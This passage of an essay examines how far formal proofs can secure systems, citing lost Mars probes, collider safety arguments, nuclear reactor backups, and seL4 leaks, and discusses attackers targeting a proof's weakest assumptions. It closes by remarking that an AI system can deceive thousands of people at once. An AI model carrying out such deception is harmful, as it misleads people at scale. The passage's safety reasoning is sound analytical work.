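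Even this overstates what proofs would have achieved. One of the two software categories includes wrong commands sent by people, which is how the Soviet Union lost Phobos 1 in 1988. For the European lander Schiaparelli, the table lists a gyroscope as the first part to go wrong, after which the software responded badly. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a program on the ground supplied thruster data in imperial units to software designed for metric units. A proof would have caught that only if the specifications had stated the units. Photographs from 2015 show Beagle 2, another of the six, on the surface with some of its solar panels still folded, which suggests a mechanical fault.

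However, the share of losses due to software isn't fixed. Many of the early losses happened because Soviet rockets exploded or failed to ignite. Of the 13 lost craft in the table that were launched after 1990, four (31%) were lost to software failures. As rockets, batteries and antennas become more reliable, software accounts for more of the remaining risk, and proofs about it become more valuable. So Dickson is right that most of the risk was outside the software, but his percentage doesn't carry over to other systems, and it comes from probes that nobody was trying to crash.

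### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to expert reports about catastrophes, with A as the statement that the report's argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

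Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York began work in 2000, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a form of matter that would destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took around 30 steps. If each had even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far larger than the risk it estimated. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. Part of the argument relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be here to notice if they had. The corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so the flaw was harmless, but the experts didn't know that when they switched the collider on.

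A smaller probability in the report doesn't help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had assessed the safety of a later collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. Any human argument is more likely than that to contain a mistake.

Ord and colleagues separate three ways an argument can fail: the theory is wrong, the model omits something relevant, or the calculation contains a mistake. Suppose the theory is right with probability 99.9%, the model is adequate with probability 95%, and the calculation is correct with probability 97%. If the three are independent, the argument fails with probability 7.9%. A proof checker brings the calculation close to certainty, which reduces the probability of failure to 5.1%, almost all of it due to the model.

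Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, shows how a model can fail even when the theory is well understood. Its designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Checking their calculation by machine would not have revealed the omission.

The best remedy that Ord and colleagues offer is to combine independent arguments. A later safety report, on CERN's Large Hadron Collider, argued that small black holes would evaporate at once. In case that was wrong, it argued that any stable ones would keep an electric charge, so naturally occurring ones would have detectable effects. In case that was wrong too, it showed that dangerous black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. A proof about an AI system would similarly be more convincing alongside tests and monitoring that don't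 rely on the proof's model.

### Accidents and adversaries

As with proof checkers and processors, a second layer adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) describes Bev Littlewood's idea for combining a proof with other evidence, which is to assign a probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in use. Perfection is a stronger property than meeting a specification, because the specification must also be right.

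Nuclear plants often have a complicated control system and a simple backup that shuts the reactor down. Rushby warns against multiplying the two failure rates, because a situation that defeats one system is probably difficult and so more likely to defeat the other. But a perfect backup never fails, however difficult the situation. Whether the backup is perfect depends on its design, which doesn't change from one emergency to the next. So if the main system fails in one emergency out of 1,000, and the backup has a 1% chance of not being perfect, both fail in at most one emergency out of 100,000. A simple system with a proof is a good candidate for the backup.

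This calculation holds only if emergencies happen by chance. An attacker who knows which situation defeats the main system will create it, so the figure of one in 1,000 no longer applies. Only the backup's 1% remains, and the attacker can look for a flaw in the backup too.

An attacker will look for the weakest of a proof's assumptions. If nine are 99.9% certain and one is 80% certain, he has about a 20% chance of finding that one false, even though the average certainty is almost 98%. He can also make an assumption false, for instance by heating a chip, bribing a guard or writing to the engineer. A figure of 99% measured over years of normal use doesn't account for that. P(failure | not A) is the probability of failure when an assumption A is false. It may be quite small if the only threat is accidents, because most broken assumptions happen to do no damage, but it is safer to assume that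 it is close to 1 if there is a capable attacker.

### What fewer routes are worth

Anyone attacking a verified system has to exploit one of the proof's assumptions. This makes the system easier to defend, because attackers have fewer routes available and defenders have the same list of assumptions. Gerwin Klein, who led the verification of seL4, didn't consider this an absolute guarantee, but in 2009 he called it "definitely a big deal".

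In late 2012, the team that had just proved that the seL4 kernel keeps separate programs from communicating warned that the proof didn't cover parts of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found a leak of this kind. The ARM processor keeps a small record of certain memory operations, and the kernel wasn't clearing it when switching between programs, so one program could have used it to signal to the next. The team then focused on that gap and began using a formal model of the processor to search for other leftover state.

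The remaining attacks also tend to take more effort per target. Someone who finds a bug in a popular program can attack a million machines at once from another continent, while someone who has to open a case and attach probes to a chip can attack only one machine at a time and may get caught. Even if each attempt is as likely to succeed, far fewer targets will suffer. Deception used to have a similar limit, because a fraudster could hold only so many conversations in a day, but an AI system can talk to thousands of people at the same time.
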